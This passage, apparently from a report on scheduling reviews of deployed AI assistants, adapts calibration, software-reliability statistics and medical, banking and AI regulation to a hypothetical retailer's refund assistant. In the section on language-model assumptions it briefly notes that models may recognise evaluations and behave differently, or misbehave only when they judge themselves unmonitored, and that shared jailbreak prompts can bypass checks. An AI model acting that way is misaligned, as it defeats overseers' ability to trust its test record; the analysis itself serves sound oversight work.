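Under the standard, operators also compare the number of emergencies with the number assumed in the design. If emergencies are twice as common as expected, accidents will be too, even if the valve is as reliable as predicted. The retailer faces the same problem when more customers than expected ask about refunds.

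Proof testing also shows where a shorter interval is useless. Suppose the annual test can find only 80% of faults, and the rest persist until an overhaul every ten years. With the original 0.01 faults a year, the undetectable faults alone put the valve out of action 1% of the time, and testing more often will not reduce that. Similarly, if a review of an assistant uses a grader that can't see the payment records, holding it every week will not reveal false refund messages, so the retailer has to improve the review itself.

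US nuclear power stations once needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change most of the test frequencies in their licences. NEI 04-10, guidance from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, describes how a station can change them itself, using a method the Commission has accepted. The station first calculates how much a longer interval would add to the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core. A single change may add up to about 1 in a million, and all the changes together up to about 1 in 100,000. A panel of the station's experts then considers what the calculation leaves out, such as operating experience. After the change, the station keeps tracking the equipment, and the panel reviews the interval again if the equipment performs poorly.

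AI developers have no comparably mature model for calculating how much a longer interval would increase the risk of serious harm, so they can copy the procedure more easily than the calculation. They could still require a written estimate of the added risk and a panel's agreement before extending an interval, and a return to the previous interval if the estimate proves too optimistic.

### Calendar time or exposure

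Applying any of these rules to an AI system is an extrapolation, and none of the numbers used for instruments will transfer directly.

A model's weights do not wear with use as a length gauge does. Many of the changes that take an assistant out of tolerance happen regardless of how much it is used, such as when the supplier replaces the model, the bank changes its payment times, or the shop introduces new products. If the interval were measured only in conversations, a little-used assistant could run for years without review despite these changes. ILAC and OIML warn against timing by use for this kind of equipment.

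Exposure also matters because attackers learn from their attempts and harm grows with the number of people affected. Suppose the retailer's traffic triples to 300,000 conversations a month and the hazard per month stays the same. The target rule still gives 2.6 months. Under the cost rule, the monthly harm triples to $1.5 million and the interval falls from 2 months to about 1.15. The shorter interval covers about 346,000 conversations, up from 200,000, so the cost rule can't be reduced to a fixed number of months or conversations.

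A practical compromise is to base the schedule on both time and usage, as car makers do for servicing. The retailer might review the assistant after two months or 350,000 conversations, whichever comes first.

### A floor and a ceiling

A review based on failure counts needs enough new failures to distinguish a real change from chance. As calculated earlier, detecting a doubled rate takes about ten expected failures, or 100,000 conversations at the retailer's predicted rate. One month is therefore a sensible minimum interval for the retailer. If it reviewed the same count every week, the changes it saw would be mostly due to chance.

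The floor can be longer than the interval a rule requires. With a 99% target and a hazard of 0.02, the retailer should review the assistant every half month, but the count will be too low to support reviews that frequent. The retailer could reduce the hazard to 0.01, perhaps by getting the supplier to agree to give notice before replacing the model, which would lengthen the target rule's interval to one month. It could also base the extra reviews on other evidence, such as running the current version on a large set of saved refund questions. It should not just wait for the count to build up, because that takes far too long for the rarest failures.

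The first review should come after the minimum interval, because a new prediction has not yet been checked. At least three of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by a factor of three or more. If the retailer's forecasts were as unreliable, a category limited to three times its predicted rate would have about a 15% chance of being over the limit on the day of release. A 95% target allows only a 5% chance over the whole interval, so no estimate of the hazard can justify a longer wait before the first count.

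The interval also needs a ceiling, because a long good record would otherwise lengthen it indefinitely. After 100 good months, the gamma update gives an interval of 7.7 months, and after 500 it gives 28. Both figures assume that next year's hazard will match the past. NIST does not let legal metrology laboratories use intervals longer than ten years without exceptional analysis, even for a steel ruler.

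One reason ILAC and OIML give for avoiding very long intervals is that a laboratory may have to recall or repeat more work when it finds a fault. The retailer could set its maximum interval the same way, by deciding how many customers it could realistically find and repay. If the assistant's false refund messages rose to 50 a month just after a review, a six-month interval would leave 300 customers to repay, and a two-year interval would leave 1,200.

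### Triggers and severity

Triggers allow longer intervals between scheduled reviews because they catch some breaches earlier. Suppose the monthly monitoring detects 80% of breaches soon after they occur. The scheduled review is then needed only for the remaining 20%, whose hazard is 0.004 a month. The target rule gives an interval of almost 13 months, and the cost rule gives about four and a half.

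Allowing for the breaches that monitoring catches lengthens the interval a lot, but the retailer may have guessed what share it catches. If monitoring catches only half of them, the probability of getting through the 13 months without an undetected breach is 88% instead of 95%. The retailer should test the monitor with known failures before relying on it to lengthen the interval.

A single serious incident, a new model, a changed system prompt or a new tool should trigger a review without any statistical test. The tests described earlier can also trigger a review, for example when a CUSUM chart crosses its threshold or the share of refund conversations exceeds 10%.

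Severity enters the target rule through *R* and the cost rule through *d*. The retailer might require 90% for unhelpful replies, 95% for false refund messages and 99% for revealing one customer's details to another. At a hazard of 0.02, the intervals would be 5.3, 2.6 and 0.5 months. (For a severe failure that has never occurred, the hazard itself is the difficulty.)

Different targets for different categories only help if the retailer also schedules the categories separately. Castrup describes the effect of using a single schedule for an instrument that measures several quantities. Laboratories usually declare the whole instrument out of tolerance if any one quantity is, so a few unstable quantities shorten the interval for all of them. The laboratory then recalibrates the stable ones needlessly, and it may have no record of which quantity was out of tolerance.

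If an assistant had 20 failure categories, each with an independent hazard of 0.02 a month, the chance that at least one had breached its limit would at first grow by about 0.4 a month, and a 95% target for the assistant as a whole would require a review every four days. Castrup mentions a remedy called *stratified calibration*, in which the laboratory sets each quantity's interval to a multiple of the shortest one and, at each visit, calibrates only the quantities that are due. The retailer could check disclosures of customer data at every review, refund messages at every second or third, and unhelpful replies at every fifth.

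### Whether short-lived models leave too few intervals

The main objection to these rules is that AI models do not last long enough. GPT-5.2, for example, replaced GPT-5.1 after about four weeks. An operator may hold only one or two reviews of a model before it is replaced, which is too few to estimate the hazard reliably.

The objection is correct for a single category of a single model. After three good months, the retailer's interval would move only from 2.6 months to 2.7, so the review date would depend almost entirely on the original guess. Even an estimate based on four breaches has a standard error of about half its value, and at 0.02 breaches a month, four would take 200 months, or nearly 17 years.

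When records are short, the usual answer is to pool data across categories. Twenty categories observed for ten months provide 200 category-months. Calibration laboratories routinely pool data across instruments. ILAC and OIML recommend statistical methods for large groups of identical instruments, and NIST accepts data from similar equipment as a reason to change an interval. Short records are a familiar problem in calibration too, and Bare's *Simplified Calibration Interval Analysis* offers a method specifically for laboratories that have them.

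But failure categories differ from one another more than instruments of the same model do. Suppose two of the 20 have a hazard of 0.10 and the other 18 have one of about 0.011. The average is 0.02, so every category gets an interval of 2.6 months, but each of the two high-hazard categories has only a 77% chance of staying within its limit for that long. The breaches may also share a cause. If a single model update pushed four categories over their limits, the retailer has observed one event in ten months and should trust the estimate much less than if the four breaches had been separate.

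A reasonable compromise is to start each category from the pooled record, but at less than full weight. Four breaches in 200 category-months then count as one in 50, the prediction used above. Each category updates that prediction with its own record. If a category breaches its limit after ten months, its review interval drops to 1.5 months, while the intervals for the others lengthen slightly. The size of the discount is a judgement the retailer should make in advance.

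Measured rates can provide more evidence than a count of breaches, and Castrup expects them to give usable intervals from less data, but they are useful only with enough traffic. If the retailer has three monthly counts of around 10, the standard error of the monthly rise is about 2.2, which is larger than the predicted rise. With a million conversations a month, the standard error would be about 0.7, and three months would be enough to notice a serious drift.

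Pooling data from successive models is harder to justify, because an old model's record may be a poor guide to how much failure rates can jump with a new one. Keeping two records is probably better. The first lists breaches that occurred while a model was in use and is used to estimate the monthly hazard. The second lists breaches that appeared with a new release and is used to decide how much checking each release needs before and immediately after it.

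If the supplier releases a new model every two months and each release triggers a review, a review scheduled for 2.6 months never falls due. The target rule is then needed only to determine whether the retailer should hold another review between releases. At a hazard of 0.02, the retailer doesn't need one. At 0.08, it should hold one about 19 days after each release, although its count of false refund messages would not be informative for another week and a half.

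## What a record without failures can justify

The interval rules all require a hazard, and the retailer can't estimate one for a failure that has never happened. Suppose the assistant has handled 600,000 conversations in its first six months without revealing one customer's details to another. Such a disclosure would be much more serious than a false refund message. The retailer wants to know whether six months without a disclosure justify waiting longer before the next review.

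### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a disclosure in one conversation. If conversations are independent, the probability of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, *np* must be about 3, which gives the *rule of three*:

upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

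For 600,000 clean conversations, the bound is 1 in 200,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the record can't show that. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the retailer would need 30 million clean conversations, which is 25 years of its current traffic. A single disclosure during those years would raise the requirement to about 47 million conversations.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same calculation to automated cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The report gives the mileage a fleet would need to show, with 95% confidence, how it compares with human drivers:

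| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, the absence of deaths showed only that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. As a fleet drives more miles, it provides useful evidence about crashes first, then injuries, then deaths. An AI developer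 should likewise expect its deployment record to provide less evidence about the failures it fears most than about other failures.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone. They recommended pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise through scheduled safety reviews as evidence came in.

### Why another equal period is an even bet

The rule of three limits the failure rate, but the retailer also needs to know how likely a disclosure is before the next review. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived an answer for an observer with almost no prior knowledge:

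1. Failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the probability of none during a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*).
2. Before seeing the record, the observer treats every value of λ as equally plausible. This is a *flat prior*.
3. After a clean period *t*₀, the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀). Scaled so that the total is 1, it becomes *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀).
4. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) over these values gives the probability of a further clean period *t*:

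∫ *t*₀ e^(−λ(*t*₀ + *t*)) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half. After six failure-free months, the retailer has a 50% chance of another six and a 6-in-7 chance of one more.

To be 95% sure that the next review interval will pass without a failure, the retailer can therefore make it only one nineteenth as long as its failure-free record. Six months without a failure justify an interval of about ten days. If the retailer doubled the interval after every clean review, each new interval would be slightly longer than the whole record so far, and the chance of getting through it without a failure would be slightly below 50%.

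Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic, because people usually know something about how a system was built. A stronger prior allows a longer interval, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. The retailer's gamma distribution for its degradation hazard, with a shape of 1 and an exposure of 50 months, changes the formula to (50 + *t*₀) / (50 + *t*₀ + *t*). At a 95% target, this allows an interval of 2.6 months before there is any record, and each additional month of interval requires 19 more clean months. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of concluding, after a clean test of 1,000 hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. Before the test begins, one prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance of running that long.

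Civil aviation authorities ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate this, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. For software, regulators accept evidence of good engineering practice instead. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in 1993.

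Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made it more important to ask whether the simulation and the program that grades the results can be trusted. If a developer ran 30 million simulated conversations with a language model without a failure, errors in the simulation and the grader would limit what that result could prove.

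### Conservative Bayesian inference

Airliners still carry passengers, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers a justification. When a new type enters service, the authorities need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If no failures occur in those months, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. The retailer could treat its review intervals the same way, but it has to start with a stronger belief than the flat prior.

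Conservative Bayesian inference lets the retailer justify less prior belief. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior probability distribution over all possible failure rates. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the conservative version starts from partial knowledge, considers every prior consistent with it, and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

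*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) requires only one number, the probability that the system cannot produce the failure at all. Suppose the retailer puts this probability at 80% because a separate program checks a customer's login before releasing any record. The retailer does not have to guess how often disclosures would occur if that program had a flaw.

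A flaw that caused frequent disclosures would almost certainly have shown itself already, and an extremely rare one would probably stay hidden for the next six months too. The worst case lies between them, at a rate of about 1 disclosure in 800,000 conversations, or 0.75 expected disclosures in six months. For that rate:

1. The probability of six clean months despite the flaw is e^(−0.75), or 47.2%.
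2. The clean record lowers the probability of a flaw from 20% to 0.2 × 0.472 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.472), or 10.6%.
3. If the flaw exists, the next six months have a 52.8% chance of at least one disclosure. Multiplied by 10.6%, this is 5.6%.

The chance of another six clean months is therefore at least 94.4%, no matter how often a flawed assistant would disclose details, compared with 50% under the flat prior.

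Bishop and colleagues calculated how strong the initial belief must be for several lengths of the next period:

| Next period, compared with the clean record | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record adds the most confidence when the next step is short. A retailer that is only 50% sure the failure is impossible can be 95% sure, after ten clean months, that the next two will also be clean. In the last row, the retailer has to be almost as confident before the record as it wants to be afterwards.

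The periods in the table are amounts of use rather than lengths of time. If the assistant's traffic has grown steadily from zero, the next equal amount of use takes 41% as long as the first, so six months without failures support a review interval of two and a half months.

A prior belief can also shorten the driving test, though less than one might hope. Bishop and colleagues report that somebody already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to become 95% confident that the cars met the target.

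The result is a lower bound only if the initial belief is sound, and engineers have been badly wrong about how reliable their systems were. Bishop and colleagues mention early Space Shuttle software with a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. One way to put a number on the initial belief is to look at earlier products. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini give the next attempt a probability of success of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Four successes would give 83%, just enough for an equal period at 95%. However, success here means that the product really was reliable enough, and a few months without failures from each of four assistants would not establish that.

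It is also hard to believe that a language model cannot produce a given failure, since it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Bishop and colleagues see a similar problem with cars meant for ordinary roads. They start from a belief that the cars' accident rate is very low, and use the table only for a short early period, when an accident would still be improbable at that rate. The retailer's 80% is defensible only because it concerns the login check, a small conventional program. For a failure that no such program can block, such as bad medical advice, the retailer would have no comparable starting point.

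### Where the assumptions fail for language models

The calculations so far assume independent uses. Suppose customers ask every distinct question ten times, and the assistant handles it the same way each time. Thirty million clean conversations then contain only 3 million separate trials, so the bound is 1 in a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative inference to runs that affect each other by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous one did. A clean record contains no data on that chance, so the retailer can't tell from it whether a first disclosure would be an isolated case or the start of hundreds.

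The system also has to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. The only remedy they see is a long run without failures after the change. If the retailer's supplier replaces the model every two months, no version handles more than 200,000 conversations, and the bound never gets below about 1 in 67,000.

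Discarding the whole record whenever something changes may be too strict. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much of an automated vehicle's record remains useful when its surroundings change. In its example, the vehicle moves to a milder setting, where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios there, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4% without the old record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting. A longer old record would add little. A new group of customers could easily be more demanding than the old one, in which case the retailer should expect its old record to add less confidence than in this example.

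Finally, the bound depends on somebody noticing the failures. If the grader detects only half of all disclosures, the retailer needs 60 million apparently clean conversations instead of 30 million to reach the same bound, and if it detects none, no number is enough. A customer whose details went to a stranger may never find out, and when a chatbot helps somebody plan a crime, the harm happens elsewhere and perhaps much later.

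Adversaries break several of these assumptions at once. A clean record shows that past attacks failed, but attackers keep trying new ones. If one person finds a prompt that gets past the login check and posts it online, the assistant could go from no disclosures in 30 million conversations to a thousand in a day, which no constant rate λ can describe. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. For determined attackers, the hours that skilled testers have spent trying to break the current version are probably a better measure of exposure than the number of ordinary conversations.

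Models identify most conventional evaluations as tests and may behave differently in them, so a developer should not add clean test runs to the count of clean uses. Real use is better evidence, but a model that misbehaved only when it judged that it was unmonitored would also have a clean record in all the traffic it judged to be monitored.

### Near misses

A retailer that has no disclosures to count can count the events that come just before one. Suppose the assistant tried to open the wrong customer's record six times in 600,000 conversations, and the login check stopped it each time. The 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is then about 1 in 51,000. If staff test the check separately by staging 300 such attempts and it blocks them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. Multiplying the two bounds gives a disclosure rate below about 1 in 5 million, with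 at least 90% confidence, whereas the clean record alone gave a bound of 1 in 200,000.

This gain depends on the check working as well in real cases as in staged ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which several teams wrote the same program independently. The versions failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Similarly, somebody who has stolen a password may deceive both the assistant and the login check. Bishop and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can estimate a safety monitor's effectiveness separately from the particular car it monitors. The retailer's figure also leaves out disclosures that bypass the check, for example if the assistant repeats details from another customer's conversation.

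The retailer should record what kind of near miss each blocked attempt was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that count errors without distinguishing missed dangers from unnecessary interventions can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also note that if a car brakes and nothing happens, someone still has to work out whether it would have crashed otherwise. Some of the retailer's six blocked attempts may have been harmless, such as a customer opening an order placed from a spouse's account.

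For language models, the elicitation probabilities described earlier can reveal attacks that nearly work. Sampling enough answers to estimate them takes a lot of compute, so for most of their experiments Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer or of a telltale word in it. This needs much less compute, but the result may not match the probability that the model gives useful instructions.

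### Testing risky cases more heavily

The retailer can also use stratified sampling, described earlier, in its tests. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves an account that several people share, and disclosures can happen only in those conversations. If the retailer tests 30,000 of them and finds no disclosure, the disclosure rate in shared-account conversations is below 1 in 10,000, so the overall rate is below 1 in 10 million. Showing this with randomly chosen conversations would have taken 30 million.

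*Importance sampling* is the general form of this method. The tester chooses how often each kind of case appears, then multiplies each failure by a weight:

weight = share of real use / share of the test

If shared accounts make up half of the test, a failure involving one has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. A failure in any other conversation has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so it counts about a thousand times as much. One unexpected disclosure from an ordinary account could therefore sharply raise the estimate. If the retailer cannot rule out such disclosures, it still needs about 30 million failure-free conversations with ordinary accounts to get the same bound. Weighted sampling reduces the testing needed only to the extent that the retailer knows which conversations are risky. Salako and Muhammad report that developers have used importance sampling to test automated cars,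 and that such methods usually need detailed data or a validated simulation.

### A fixed maximum for severe failures

Near misses and weighted tests can tighten the bound considerably, but both rely on assumptions that may stop being true between reviews. Each severe category therefore needs its own maximum review interval. British nuclear guidelines limit confidence in a similar way. According to Littlewood and Strigini, analysts could never assume that a plant's critical software fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, so the plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

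Any fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini object to quoting such figures as if they applied to every system, because what an assessor can justify depends on the system and the evidence. The retailer should therefore set a separate maximum for each category, perhaps three months for disclosures of customer data.

The disclosure count will usually still be zero at each of these reviews, so there is little point in spending time on it. The retailer can instead try newly published attacks, stage another 300 attempts against the login check, and find out whether customers have started using the assistant in ways its tests did not cover.

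## Review schedules in law and company policy

Regulators and companies have already set review intervals for products. Their schedules differ in the default interval, what can change it, and whether predictions made before release play any part.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the statistical models that US banks use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are the companies' own rules for the most severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

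| Schedule | Default interval | What can change it | Part played by a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU medicines | Six months for two years, one year for two years, then three years | Regulators, through a published list or a direct request | Companies list known and suspected risks before approval |
| EU medical devices | One year for classes IIb and III, two years for class IIa | New findings can bring an update forward | Manufacturers report a significant rise above the foreseeable frequency of incidents |
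| ISO 14971, for device makers | None | Field data that affect safety | Manufacturers compare field data with the estimated risk |
| US change control plans for devices | None | A change outside the plan needs a new submission | Developers fix the pass mark for future versions |
| US bank models | None since April 2026, previously one year | The bank's own judgement | Banks compare model outputs with real outcomes |
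| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | The provider's monitoring plan | Providers state the accuracy that users can expect |
| EU code of practice, as OpenAI applies it | Six months | A material change or a serious incident | OpenAI records when its safety argument may stop holding |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Three to six months | A much more capable or riskier model | None required |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Every covered release | Significant new information | None required |

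None of the nine has a rule that sets a new review date based on how far observed behaviour differs from the prediction. The medical-device rules come closest because they require a predicted frequency.

### Medicines: an interval that lengthens with age

Under the EU's medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, a company must send regulators periodic safety update reports, which reassess a medicine's benefits and risks using everything learned since the last report. On the default cycle, the company submits eight reports on a new medicine in its first ten years on the market, compared with 20 at a constant six-month interval.

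The interval lengthens as the medicine ages, whatever the earlier reports contained. Four years without a new problem would not justify a three-year interval on their own, because under the flat prior from the previous section they give only a 4-in-7 chance (57%) of another three years without one. The three-year interval is defensible because companies must also report each suspected serious reaction within 15 days, and regulators can demand a periodic report at any time.

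Regulators can also replace the default schedule. The European Medicines Agency publishes a list that sets a reporting date and frequency for each active substance, and every company selling that substance follows it. This lets regulators pool all the evidence on one substance and assess it together. A company may ask for a different frequency for public health reasons, to avoid duplicate assessments, or to match schedules in other countries, but the regulators decide. Changes take effect six months after publication, which is too slow for emergencies, so regulators then request reports directly.

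The prediction is mostly qualitative. Before approval, the company writes a risk management plan that lists the important known risks, the suspected ones and the gaps in the evidence, such as a lack of data on pregnant women. Later reports can confirm or remove items. The product information gives side-effect frequencies, but in wide bands. "Uncommon" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 patients, so a side effect could become several times more frequent and stay in the same band.

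### Medical devices: a predicted frequency required by law

The EU's medical device regulation, 2017/745, sets review intervals by risk class. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices, such as ventilators (class IIb) and pacemakers (class III), must update their safety reports at least once a year. Manufacturers of class IIa devices, such as hearing aids, must do so at least every two years. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices update a shorter report when necessary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed less frequent updates.

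Each periodic report must include sales, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. These figures indicate the extent of exposure to the device.

Article 88 of the regulation sets up a comparison much like the retailer's. The manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, that could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. It measures the increase against the foreseeable frequency in its technical documentation. The manufacturer also has to write the statistical method and the observation period into its monitoring plan. (Serious incidents have their own deadlines, and the manufacturer reports them individually.)

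If this rule applied, the retailer might state in its plan that it expects 10 false refund messages a month and will test each month's count at the 5% level. The threshold would then be 16, and the retailer would have to report the 18 failures it observed. If the plan allowed for error in the forecast, as in the earlier calculation with the gamma distribution, the threshold would be 25 and the retailer wouldn't have to report. Both methods are defensible, but the plan has to name one, so the retailer can't choose between them after seeing the count.

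The report goes to the authorities, who can investigate and require action, but the date of the next periodic report stays the same. A manufacturer could also avoid reports by stating a high foreseeable frequency.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has a broader version of the same duty. Before release, the manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of each harm. Afterwards, it collects information from production and use, and checks for hazards it had not recognised and estimated risks that are no longer acceptable. If it finds either, it reviews its risk file and decides whether to reassess the risk or add new controls. The standard sets no review interval, because the manufacturer is supposed to keep doing this for as long as people use the device.

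### Change control plans in the United States

Software changes more often than hardware such as a pacemaker, and a full regulatory review of every update would be slow. In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

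The plan contains a prediction that a new version will be safe enough to release if it meets the stated pass mark. Suppose the retailer's plan lets it install a new model that makes at most 20 false refund messages in 5,000 saved refund conversations, about a month's supply. Under the Poisson model, a version at the tolerance limit, with 30 expected failures, would pass only about 4% of the time. A version that failed at the originally predicted rate would almost always pass, and one that failed at twice that rate would pass 56% of the time. The version with twice the predicted rate would still be within the tolerance limit, but the retailer would need a new prediction for it.

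Such a plan reduces the number of reviews that new versions trigger. It doesn't set a date for reviewing an unchanged version, which can also deteriorate.

In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, without imposing new duties. It asked which measurements developers use, where they get data after release, and what triggers a closer evaluation.

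### US banks lose the annual review

From 2011 until 2026, US supervisors advised banks to review each model at least once a year (Protiviti, 2026). The revised guidance of 17 April 2026 sets no fixed interval. According to the Federal Reserve, the timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, the limits of the data and "other practical constraints".

The revised guidance still includes *outcomes analysis*, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If the bank finds material errors, or persistent deviations outside performance thresholds it set itself, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. For example, if a loan model predicted 200 defaults in a year and 300 occurred, the bank would ask whether the model still works. The guidance links the result to changing the model rather than to changing the date of the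 next validation, although a bank is free to do both.

The more a bank relies on a model, the more work it does to oversee it. A bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch whether it becomes important. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. An AI developer could treat a new forecast the same way until it has the first count of failures.

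The revised guidance is also less binding. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies that issued the guidance, had already told community banks that they did not have to validate models every year.

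The new text would not directly cover a bank's use of the retailer's assistant, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". They expect banks to rely on their general risk management for such systems. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers follow a monitoring plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. The article does not set an interval for reviewing the data.

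Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires something close to a prediction. The instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 72 requires monitoring that lets the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy. A provider could therefore compare the stated accuracy with the observed accuracy and use the gap to set the date of its next review, though the Act doesn't specify how large a gap matters.

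*Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) argues that providers will need harmonised technical standards and clearer guidance on monitoring plans, because the law has moved ahead of the available methods. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The retailer's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

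### Six months under the code of practice

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 partly to show its compliance. The company writes a Model Report for each covered model on its *systemic risks*, such as the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

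For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary in three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

An update can also come earlier, because OpenAI will reassess the risks if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting them. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The framework itself is assessed at least every 12 months.

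The six-month date may seldom matter, because newer reasoning models superseded GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT within about three months each. Once a model is no longer one of OpenAI's most capable, it can stay in use, but only the earlier triggers apply to it.

OpenAI also records "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its case for accepting a risk may no longer hold. If it set thresholds for these conditions, like those in the safety performance indicators for self-driving vehicles, people could tell in advance which observations would lead to an earlier review.

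### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the remaining risk of catastrophe. Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, allows the report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changed a safeguard just after that cut-off and published its next report six months after the last, readers might not learn of the change for seven months.

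Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also produce one, within 30 days, after a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misaligned behaviour, or of automating research, than those it has analysed. Neither requirement covers a rise in the failure rate of a model already on the market.

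In each Risk Report, Anthropic also reports where its safeguards departed from those described in the previous report, and whether its decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable in light of new information. These comparisons between expectation and experience test Anthropic's conduct and judgement. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to predict failure rates or check such predictions.

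The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to repeat its evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its policy updates page that the latest round had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months in the new version, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests and left teams too little time to improve their methods. A rushed test may make a model look safer than it is, because testers can miss some of what it can do.

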